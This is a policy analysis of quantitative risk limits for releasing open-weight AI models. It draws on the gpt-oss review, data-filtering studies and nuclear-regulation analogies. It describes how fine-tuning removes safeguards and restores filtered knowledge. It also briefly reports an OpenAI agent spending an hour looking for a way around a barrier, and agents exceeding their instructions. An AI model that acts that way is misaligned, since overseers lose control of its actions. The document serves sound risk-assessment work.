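OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on the study before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that they made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered highly urgent. SecureBio also helped test the altered model.

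One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI declined was to measure how well an open model could supply the answers that closed models refuse to give. The company replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless substitute questions in most of its tests, so the comparison would reveal little. That is a fair criticism of the proposed test, but it doesn't settle how much an open model would help an attacker, who can use a strong closed model for the harmless steps of a plan and an open one for the rest.

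METR mainly objected that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for calling a model High. The company said it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them or explain the reasoning behind them. Outsiders could see the test scores but not which scores would have stopped the release.

METR's review was narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider developers with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR's example of such a developer is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result. The start-up may mean no harm, but anyone could then download a more dangerous model without paying for the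 training. A risk model for the whole life of gpt-oss would need to include this scenario.

Even with these gaps, the study was far more informative than a refusal rate. Other developers often leave out basic facts about their safeguards. Casper and colleagues find that model cards often omit how much training data the developer filtered. Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta's framework treats its thresholds as tripwires that can stop a release, but describes safeguards only in general terms. They also find that developers often leave out safety margins for later improvements in a model. A company that has published the weights can't add a missing margin later by tightening its filters, as a company with an API can.

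### Filtering the training data

As Ziosi and colleagues describe, safety engineers prefer a design that is safe in itself, then guards and protective devices, and finally instructions for users. Once a model's weights are published, users can remove the guards and ignore the instructions, which leaves only the design. For a language model, the closest thing to a safe design is never having learned the dangerous material.

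In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed relevant documents. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, and in one version they ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier to determine which to keep. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation for training. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the target subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

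The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers usually need no more than several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power. They note that the harmless substitute data and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, though the attacker in OpenAI's study could have afforded several times that.

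The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the request. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, reduced this problem. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the information may gain little from the model, but this is less reassuring if the attacker needs help to understand the information.

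Later results are mixed:

- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge during training, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In a model with 1 billion parameters, restoring it took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone.
- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at tasks involving those proteins, without harming their work on others. The effect was greater in larger models.
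- *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) warns that attackers may still be able to recover filtered abilities in biological models by fine-tuning them or examining their internal activity.
- OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

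Filtering seems to work best when a developer thoroughly removes a broad area of science. Casper and colleagues find that it works less well for niche scientific topics and for tendencies such as toxicity. It is also unclear whether filtering can help with cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

A risk model should treat filtering as a delay, because one group that restores the knowledge can share its version with everyone. Suppose 20 groups try each year, each with an independent 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds in the first year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the filtering in the misuse example removed all the added risk for two years and none after that, the five-year total would fall from 0.025 to 0.015. This 40 percent reduction is useful, but much smaller than the 90 percent that the example assumes for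 API safeguards.

### Does an irreversible decision always need the highest tier?

It seems reasonable to require a Tier 3 risk model before every publication, because a developer can't undo a mistaken one. In the earlier calculation, analysis lost its value when the company could quickly withdraw a dangerous model, which it can't do once the weights are public. A company that withholds the weights this year can still release them next year, so it can take the time to do a full analysis.

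The main objection is that irreversibility makes a harm last longer but does not make a harmless model dangerous. Suppose skilled testers fine-tune a small model for attacks and still get no useful help from it. In case they missed something, the analyst assumes 20 attempts a year and lets the model raise the probability of success by 0.00001, over ten years instead of five:

- 20 × 0.00001 × 10 = 0.002 severe events

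If the company can defend a low bound like this, outsiders would gain little by reproducing it. A universal Tier 3 rule would also burden universities and small companies most, because they could rarely afford such an analysis even for very weak models.

The objection succeeds for models far below dangerous capability, provided the bound covers altered versions and better tools. It doesn't apply to a model like gpt-oss, which came close to o3 in biology. In future, fewer leading open models may be that far below dangerous capability. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that these models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in September 2026. If the estimates hold, developers could be deciding in 2027 whether to publish models with similar cyber capabilities.

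### Counting the benefits

Publication can reduce some risks. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent researchers to study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Defenders can use an open model to look for weaknesses in systems whose details they can't send to another company. In the misuse example, suppose this work cuts the success of all attacks by 20 percent. The probability with the model falls from 0.0015 to 0.0012, compared with 0.001 if nobody has it:

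- 10 × (0.0012 − 0.001) = 0.002 severe events a year, instead of 0.005

If defenders cut the probability by a third, publication would add no risk, and a greater cut would make everyone safer.

However, attackers can use a model on the day it is published, while a hospital may take months to repair its systems. If the defensive benefit started only in the third year, the five-year total would be (2 × 0.005) + (3 × 0.002) = 0.016, compared with 0.01 if it started at once. The company should also leave out any benefit that defenders could get through an API, since that benefit does not require publishing the weights. It should support the 20 percent figure with evidence as strong as it requires for the attacks, because an optimistic guess about defence could otherwise cancel out a careful estimate of harm.

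The company should consider benefits that don't prevent severe events when it sets the acceptable risk, not when it estimates the risk. For example, OpenAI suggests that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter. Better medical advice doesn't make a cyberattack less likely, but it may justify accepting more risk. The company should set the limit before it sees the estimate, because otherwise it could raise the limit just enough to permit the release.

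### Trying the model behind an API first

A developer can offer a model through an API for some months before publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues recommend research on such staged releases because this approach lets developers watch for unexpected uses and change their safeguards or plans while they still can.

The value of a trial depends on how many dangerous models it would identify. In the earlier example, a release was worth 10 units, and there was a 10 percent chance that the model was dangerous, with an expected loss of 50 units. Suppose a trial delays publication at a cost of 2 units and causes no harm itself:

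- publish at once: 5 units
- trial that identifies every dangerous model: 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 units
- trial that identifies half of them: (0.9 × 8) + 0.05 × (8 − 50) = 5.1 units

A trial that misses half of the dangerous models is hardly better than none.

An API trial could easily miss that many. At 10 attempts a year, attackers would make about five in six months, each with a 0.0015 chance of success. More than 99 percent of such trials would have no severe event, and about 93 percent would have none even if the true chance of success were ten times higher. Attackers who plan to remove the safeguards also have little reason to reveal themselves while the developer is watching, and a trial can't show what people will do with tools that don't exist yet.

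A trial is better at revealing failed attempts at misuse, which help the developer estimate the number of attackers, and frequent problems, such as agents that exceed their instructions. To learn about altered versions, the developer could hire testers to fine-tune the model, as OpenAI did with its own staff. Lending the weights to outside laboratories would be the most realistic test, but each loan could lead to a leak that makes the weights public. If ten laboratories each had a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10 percent.

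### Which tier publication needs

The tiers below again come from the grading procedure, not from any source. Suppose a company accepts 0.01 severe events a year from all outside access to a model, as before, and plans to publish the weights without offering any other service. That amounts to 0.05 events over five years. Tier 1 is enough if the bound on severe events over the model's whole life is no more than 0.005.

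For the model in the misuse example, the best estimate is 0.025 from misuse. People's use of it as an agent adds 0.005 over five years, if they run it 1,000,000 times a year with safeguards as good as the developer's. The total is 0.03. If they used no safeguards at all, the agents alone would add 0.05. The table compares this model with three others, and all the figures are invented:

| Model | Estimate for its whole life | Plausible range | Result |
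|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that gives attackers no useful help | At most 0.003 | Not needed | Tier 1 is enough to publish |
| Model that helps attackers slightly | 0.006 | 0.001 to 0.03 | Tier 2 is enough to publish |
| Model in the misuse example | 0.03 | 0.006 to 0.15 | Tier 3 |
| Model that adds ten times as much risk | 0.3 | 0.06 to 1.5 | Tier 2 is enough to reject publication |

The third model needs Tier 3 because its range includes the limit of 0.05. The procedure makes an exception for harm that a company can detect and reverse, but this exception never applies to published weights. Every uncertain case therefore moves up to Tier 3, though clear cases can still stop at a lower tier.

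In a Tier 3 analysis, outsiders would repeat the developer's attempt to make the model dangerous, using their own methods and enough time and computing power to improve on the original results. They would also measure how much it costs to restore any filtered knowledge, and check the assumptions about the number of attackers and how long the model will be useful. The gpt-oss review included outside advice and some outside testing, but the reviewers could not have reproduced the decision without knowing OpenAI's thresholds.

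A company that cannot complete this work can keep the weights private and sell access, publish a less capable model, or train a new model on filtered data.

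## Whether nuclear limits on increases in risk could be used for AI

The NRC lets an operator make a change that increases a plant's risk if the increase is small and enough other protection remains. A similar rule for AI would let a developer go ahead with a decision that adds little risk. The nuclear rule works because operators have an agreed measure of risk, a fixed baseline, an estimate of total risk, a record of earlier changes, and figures precise enough to compare with a limit. AI developers have little of this, although some of the gaps could be closed.

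### Where the nuclear limits come from

The limits go back to safety goals that the NRC adopted in 1986. As the NRC explains in Regulatory Guide 1.174, the goals set the acceptable level of nuclear risk at 0.1 percent of the other risks the public faces. The NRC uses CDF as a proxy for a person's risk of dying from cancer long after an accident, and LERF as a proxy for the risk of dying soon after one.

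Some invented figures show how a goal of this kind leads to a limit. Suppose someone who lives near a plant has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of dying in some other kind of accident. The goal then allows the plant to add 5×10⁻⁷ a year. If a large early release would kill that person with a probability of 0.05, a plant at the LERF guideline just meets the goal:

- 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5×10⁻⁷ a year

The NRC's limits on increases in risk are fractions of its guidelines for total risk. The NRC considers a change without a calculation of total risk if the increase is below a hundredth of the guideline (Region III), and normally refuses to consider a change if the increase is above a tenth (Region I).

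These numbers suit a danger concentrated around a plant. If 10,000 people live nearby, a risk of 5×10⁻⁷ each comes to 0.005 expected deaths a year. An AI-assisted attack could reach almost anyone, and the same individual risk spread over 300 million people comes to 150 expected deaths a year. An AI limit would therefore have to restrict the expected number of deaths as well as the risk to each person.

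The 1986 goals also exclude sabotage, as the US PRA standard does. An analyst can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of similar pumps, but an attacker looks for the weakest point and tries again after a failure. The nuclear limits are therefore no precedent for the misuse example. They are closer to the agent example, in which nobody intends harm, but the fit is imperfect because an agent that spends an hour looking for a way around a barrier, as OpenAI's long-running model did, behaves more like an attacker than a failing pump.

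The best reply is that regulators can keep the structure of the rule and change what it measures. The NRC may be about to do this. Its existing guidelines apply to light-water reactors, the ordinary water-cooled kind, and "core damage" may mean little in some newer designs. The agency has asked for comments on its draft guide to developing new risk measures and the objectives that go with them, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

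### What an AI limit could measure

Expected deaths are the simplest measure of risk that a limit could use. If a severe event in the misuse example kills 100 people, the model adds 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 expected deaths a year. A model that adds a one in two million chance each year of killing a million people also adds 0.5. Many people would want a stricter limit on the second model, because a country can recover from the loss of 100 people much more easily than from the loss of a million. There would also be far less evidence for the estimate of one in two million.

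A government could instead limit the chance of an event above a legal harm threshold, such as the one in California's SB 53 of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Companies already have to use that threshold, and it is easy to check afterward whether an event crossed it. But such a limit would not distinguish 60 deaths from 600,000, and it would not cover separate attacks that each kill 40 people, however many there were.

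Several limits together would deal with both problems. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an Oxford meeting where experts discussed sorting AI systems into tiers by statements of the form "X% chance of Y harm". In its illustration, an 85 percent chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1 percent chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, but raising the first to 95 percent or the second to 5 percent might be unacceptable. Companies would need to have specific safeguards in place for each tier. If nobody could estimate a probability, the company would use representative scenarios instead, and if that failed too, it would use capability tests.

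The memo leaves the figures open and argues that governments and the public should set them, because companies under competitive pressure have reason to be lenient. Other industries normally work this way. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the limit on how often catastrophic accidents may happen.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers limits from other industries. Ziosi and colleagues take from it the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour and a British nuclear rule, under which a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. British operators whose risk lies between the two must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. AI could use a similar middle band, because developers would have to try to reduce a risk even when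 their estimate is too rough to show whether it is acceptable.

A limit on risk can also be used to set capability thresholds. The developer decides how much added risk is acceptable, works out which test result would indicate more than that, and then uses the test for daily decisions. This is practical because the test can be repeated every week, but the threshold can go out of date when the number of expected attempts changes. If a developer accepts 0.005 added events a year and expects 10 attempts a year, it can tolerate a rise of 0.0005 in the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attempts double, it can tolerate a rise of only 0.00025, and a model that passed the test last year may now be over the limit.

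Nuclear regulators use a similar shortcut by limiting core damage, which comes before any deaths and is easier to analyze. For AI agents, the equivalent might be an unauthorised action that no safeguard stops. The agent example has one such action a year and one severe event in a thousand years, so a company that accepts 0.001 severe events a year could allow one unstopped action a year, and it could count these actions. However, the link between unstopped actions and severe events changes whenever someone gives the agent more access, while the link between core damage and later harm in a reactor changes slowly. With access to production code, where one unstopped action in a hundred is severe, the same company could allow only one every ten years.

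Whatever the measure, a limit for each model is not enough. The NRC applies its guidelines to each reactor, and 100 reactors that each had a CDF of 10⁻⁴ per year would together have one core-damage accident a century on average. That total can't rise quickly, because reactors take years to build and each needs a license, but the number of AI models can double in a year without anyone's permission. As Caputo and colleagues put it, society is accepting risk from all companies collectively, so AI also needs a limit on the total risk and some way of dividing it among developers.

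### The baseline, and the model that someone else would publish

A nuclear operator measures an increase in risk against its own plant before the change, whereas an AI developer can choose its baseline. That choice can affect the measured increase more than anything in the risk model.

Take the open-weight example, in which publishing a model adds 0.025 severe events over five years compared with keeping it closed. Suppose the developer assumes that a rival will publish an equally capable model four months later. It then counts only the harm from those four months:

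- 0.005 × 4/12 = about 0.0017 severe events

The estimate falls to a fifteenth of what it was, although the model and the attackers are the same.

There is a sound argument for this calculation, since marginal risk is the right measure of how much difference one decision makes. Attackers who already have one capable model gain little from a second that is no better, so two equal open models are largely substitutes. Two reactors, by contrast, can both melt down, so an operator can't use the possibility of an accident at another plant to discount the risk of its own. If the rival's model really is coming, keeping this one closed prevents only four months of harm and deprives users of its benefits.

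The difficulty is that the rival may not publish. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that its model appears after four months and a 30 percent chance that no equal model appears within five years:

- (0.7 × 0.0017) + (0.3 × 0.025) = about 0.0087 severe events

That is five times the figure the developer would get if it treated the rival's release as certain. The rival may also be waiting to see what this developer does, in which case the forecast depends on the decision it is supposed to inform.

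A more serious objection is that every developer can use the argument at the same time. Suppose companies A and B have equal models. A publishes first and counts 0.0017 severe events, because it expects B to follow. B then counts none, because A's model is already available. Together they have counted 0.0017, but their releases have led to 0.025. Each calculation is correct on its own terms, but the two leave out more than 90 percent of the harm.

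Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. The cyberattack thresholds in the policies that Jackson and colleagues compared vary in the same way. Amazon asks what a model adds to publicly available research and tools, Meta compares costs with the price of criminal services on the black market, and Magic, a smaller developer, looks for a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker has to spend.

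Applied to the misuse example, with its 10 attempts a year and a 0.0015 chance of success with the new model, different baselines could give these results:

| Baseline | Chance of success under the baseline | Severe events the new model adds a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tools at all | 0.0004 | 0.011 |
| Best open model already available | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| The company's own previous model | 0.0013 | 0.002 |
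| A rival's equal model | 0.0015 | 0 |

All the numbers in the table except 0.001 and 0.0015 are invented. A company that is allowed to choose its row can pass almost any limit. If every company compares its model with the newest one on the market, total risk can also rise steadily while no single release seems to add any. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. European transport rules, which require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, would have a related weakness if applied to AI. The rule works for railways, where the state of the art tends to get safer, but newer AI models tend to be more useful to attackers.

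A few rules would remove most of the problem. When estimating the existing risk, a developer should count only models that attackers can already get, not those it expects others to release. It should also report the increase in risk since a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year, so that a gradual rise becomes visible. If a regulator knows that several companies plan to release similar models within a few months, it could treat the releases as one decision and compare the total of 0.025 with the limit. These rules will sometimes hold a company responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. That seems acceptable, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for the harm.

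### A total that nobody knows

Nuclear rules excuse an operator from calculating a plant's total risk only when the increase is very small. To see what this would mean for AI, suppose a government accepted 0.05 severe events a year from all AI systems together. No source proposes that figure. With the nuclear fractions of a hundredth and a tenth, the regions would look like this:

| Region | Added severe events a year | Decision from the earlier examples |
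|---|---|---|
| III | Below 0.0005 | Fine-tuning for vetted customers (0.0002) |
| II | 0.0005 to 0.005 | Public API access (0.0015) |
| I | Above 0.005 | Published weights, including use as an agent (0.006) |

In Region II, the developer would have to show that the total risk from all AI systems was below 0.05. No developer could do this, so a strict version of the rule would stop both the public API and the open-weight release, and allow only the smallest increases in risk.

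The historical record can't provide the total either. Three years without a severe event would show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about one a year, which is twenty times the limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.05 a year would take 60 years without an event, and by then the record would cover systems no longer in use.

Adding up separate estimates is no easier. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies mostly assess each kind of risk separately in their frameworks and leave the combined risk implicit. Economic losses, deaths and the erosion of trust have no common unit, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. In established risk management, a company can sometimes offset an increase in one risk by reducing risk elsewhere. For AI, this could let a developer accept a greater chance of a biological attack in exchange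 for better protection against fraud.

A more fundamental difference is that the NRC permits small increases in risk at plants that it already expects to run with a margin above adequate protection. An operator that uses up a little of that margin still provides adequate protection. Nobody has established that AI systems as a whole start from an acceptable level of risk, and if they don't, a small increase adds to a risk that is already unacceptable.

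The most promising way around this is to set a total for one kind of harm at a time. Caputo and colleagues name cybersecurity as one field where numerical estimates of likelihood and severity may work. Insurers, security companies and governments already collect incident reports, so analysts have a baseline for measuring an increase. Minor damage will also probably come before major damage, because AI will defeat weakly protected systems before well-protected ones. Even without an exact total, a regulator could watch the incident record and stop approving decisions in Region II when serious incidents became more frequent. The regulator would have no such warning for biological weapons, where the first event could be the worst one.

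### Many small increases

Twelve changes that each raise CDF by 9×10⁻⁷ would all fall in Region III, but together they would raise it by 1.08×10⁻⁵, which is in Region I. Nuclear regulation can deal with this because one operator runs the plant and keeps its risk model up to date, so its calculation for each new change already includes the earlier ones. The operator also has to report the cumulative effect of earlier changes when a request comes close to a guideline.

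AI has no equivalent of the single plant. Under the invented regions above, a decision that adds 0.00045 severe events a year would be in Region III. If five developers each made twelve such decisions in a year, together they would add 0.027, more than half of the total the government was willing to accept, yet none of them would see a problem in its own records.

Adding together the risks from separate models isn't always correct, however. The harm from agents does add up, because three companies that each run agents a million times a year create three million chances for something to go wrong. Misuse depends more on the best model that attackers can get, so a third open model of equal ability may add almost nothing. An industry-wide record would need to list each model's agent runs and permissions separately from what it offers to attackers. A model would be removed from the record when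 its API was withdrawn, unless its weights had been published. The record would still omit the risk from attackers who combine several models.

Several public bodies already receive part of the information. The EU's AI Office gets the assessments of companies that sign the Code of Practice, California's Office of Emergency Services gets summaries about internal use, and New York's Department of Financial Services will get incident reports. None of them receives information from the whole industry or can require a probability under current rules. Caputo and colleagues argue for more standardized practices so that governments can tell how much each system contributes to the total. They also suggest that bodies such as national AI security institutes should supply information on attackers, which companies are poorly placed to collect.

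An institute of this kind seems best placed to keep the record, if it can compel companies to report. It would then have to divide the total among developers. Granting shares in the order developers applied would reward whoever released models fastest. Equal shares would be hard on a company with far more customers than its rivals. A government could also sell shares, as some do with pollution permits, but the largest companies could outbid everyone else. Nuclear regulators have never had to choose between such methods, because one plant's allowance doesn't depend on what neighboring plants do.

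### What the published cyber-risk models found

Any numerical limit also depends on how precise the risk estimates are, and for AI the best evidence on this comes from cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models built with the four-factor method described at the start. The scenarios range from invoice tampering by an amateur to espionage by the most capable states.

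One of the nine scenarios concerns gangs that break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The baseline, with little or no use of AI, assumes 10 gangs with 200 attacks each a year, a success rate of 6.4 percent, and damage of about $0.8 million per success:

- 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The researchers then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty from Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. Nine security experts gave estimates for the ransomware scenario, discussed them as a group, and revised them. This took so much time that the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They also used simulated experts for the ransomware scenario, to compare with the human ones. To simulate the experts, they gave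 five invented professional backgrounds to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic AI model, and had a human expert check its answers for implausible values.

A computer then drew 100,000 combinations of values. It took all the factors in each combination from the same simulated expert, so that an expert who was pessimistic about one factor could also be pessimistic about the rest. The results for yearly ransomware damage were:

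| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems as of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely value in the first row is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but this doesn't mean that AI added nothing. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the table gives the peak of a lopsided distribution that lies mostly above that peak.

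Estimated risk was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. In some of those seven, AI mainly attracted more attackers, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk went down. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the highest values and lowered the mean. A developer that compared such a figure with a limit on increases in risk could conclude that its model reduced risk, even though at least part of the fall came from how the experts expressed their uncertainty.

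The human experts estimated a higher risk than the simulated experts did. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply through the model, so the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates were also more lopsided, with a few very high possibilities that raised the mean above the middle half of the range.

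The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI, so the figures don't account for a developer's safeguards. The figures also leave out any improvement in defences, and the nine scenarios don't cover all cybercrime. AI systems have become much better at hacking since October 2025, so the second row of the table may now be closer to reality than the first.

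The work is still valuable because it shows where experts disagree. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may differ a hundredfold without noticing, but they will notice if one estimates 12 gangs and the other 58. There is also some evidence that reviewers catch bad inputs. In their account of the method, Murray and colleagues report that they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave a reviewer to check, and he objected to all three. But this was one reviewer in a field with plenty of data, and a test on biological weapons or loss of control might go differently.

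### How wide ranges affect a limit

In the first row of the table, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th. Region II covers only a factor of ten, so the range of an estimate this uncertain could extend from Region III to Region I.

The NRC compares the mean with its limits, and wide ranges affect the mean strongly. Analysts often describe a quantity that is uncertain by some factor with a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical when plotted on a scale of powers of ten. If the 95th percentile is 10 times the median, the mean is 2.7 times the median. If it is 100 times the median, the mean is about 50 times the median. Suppose the median estimate for a decision is 0.0004 severe events a year, which is in Region III of the invented scheme:

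- 95th percentile 10 times the median: mean of about 0.001, in Region II
- 95th percentile 100 times the median: mean of about 0.02, in Region I

A lognormal distribution with the same 5th and 95th percentiles as the ransomware estimate would have a median of about $124 million and a mean of about $450 million. This rough fit suggests that the published range is closer to the milder of the two cases. Estimates for rarer and less familiar harms could easily be closer to the more severe case.

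It is reasonable for unlikely disasters to raise the mean, since they account for much of the expected harm, but there is little evidence about them. In the wider case, the top 5 percent of the possible values contribute 88 percent of the mean. If one team puts the 95th percentile at 100 times the median and another puts it at 200 times, their means will be about 50 and 180 times the median, even if they agree on the median itself. Whether an AI model meets a limit then depends more on what the experts imagine could happen than on the model. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that a single score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

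One way to reduce the problem is to limit the relative increase. In the misuse example, the model raises the number of severe events by half, from 0.01 to 0.015. If there were 100 attempts a year, it would still raise the number by half, from 0.1 to 0.15. The error in the number of attempts changes the absolute increase tenfold but not the relative increase. This fits the advice of Murray and colleagues, who consider their results more suitable for comparisons than for absolute claims. But a relative limit allows a larger absolute increase when the baseline risk is higher, and a 5 percent increase in a large danger may do more harm than a doubling of a tiny one. A relative limit would be useful in addition to an absolute limit, but not as a replacement for it.

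Another option is a safety buffer, which Caputo and colleagues suggest making larger when measurement error is larger and when the system is more dangerous. The simplest version would compare the 95th percentile of the risk estimate, instead of the mean, with the limit. A developer whose 95th percentile was 100 times its median would need a median below a hundredth of the limit. If better evidence cut the ratio to 10, it could go ahead with a median ten times as high. This rewards a company for measuring more carefully, whereas a rule based on the most likely value gives it no reason to look for evidence that the risk is higher. The EU Code of Practice, which leaves the size of its safety margin open, could adopt such a rule.

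### What could be carried over

The nuclear figures of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ can't be carried over to AI, because they come from a decision about accidents at one kind of reactor and the people who live near it. An AI limit would need its own decision about how many severe events a society is willing to accept, and in exchange for what benefits.

The division into regions could be used for AI if a government set the boundaries and applied them to one kind of harm at a time. A developer could use a bounding estimate for very small increases in risk, would need evidence about the total risk for larger ones, and would normally have to drop or change a plan that exceeded the upper boundary. The nuclear fractions of a hundredth and a tenth would be only a starting point, because an industry that makes dozens of decisions a year would need smaller fractions or a yearly cap on the sum of the increases.

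Closer scrutiny near a limit is the easiest nuclear practice to apply to AI, because it needs neither a known total risk nor a new agency. The grading procedure already does this by requiring a more rigorous model when the plausible range of risk includes the acceptable level. However, the limit has to be a number. Jackson and colleagues likewise argue that thresholds in company policies should be quantitative, even if the estimates are uncertain, so that people know when they are getting close to one.

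Self-approval below a cut-off would be the riskiest part to copy. The NRC's 2026 proposal would let operators approve changes up to half of the Region III limit, which would be 0.00025 severe events a year in the invented scheme. Fine-tuning for vetted customers, at 0.0002, would qualify. But the NRC would first have to accept the operator's risk model, and it would inspect the operator's decisions afterwards. Without a body to do the same for AI, self-approval would differ from what developers do now only in having a numerical limit. It should therefore be allowed only after outsiders have accepted the developer's risk model. Even then, the developer should report each decision to whoever tracks the total, and should not be able to approve publishing weights by itself, because an inspector who later found a mistake could not reverse the publication.

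A government could choose a limit for AI before risk models improve. The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986 and didn't issue its policy statement calling for wider use of PRA in regulation until 1995. Even then, it supported PRA only as far as the methods and data allowed, and called for the supporting data to be open to public review. Until estimates of AI risk improve, a limit could still settle clear cases, such as a release that exceeds it even under the most favorable plausible assumptions. It would also require developers to publish the figures behind any claim that a risk is acceptable.
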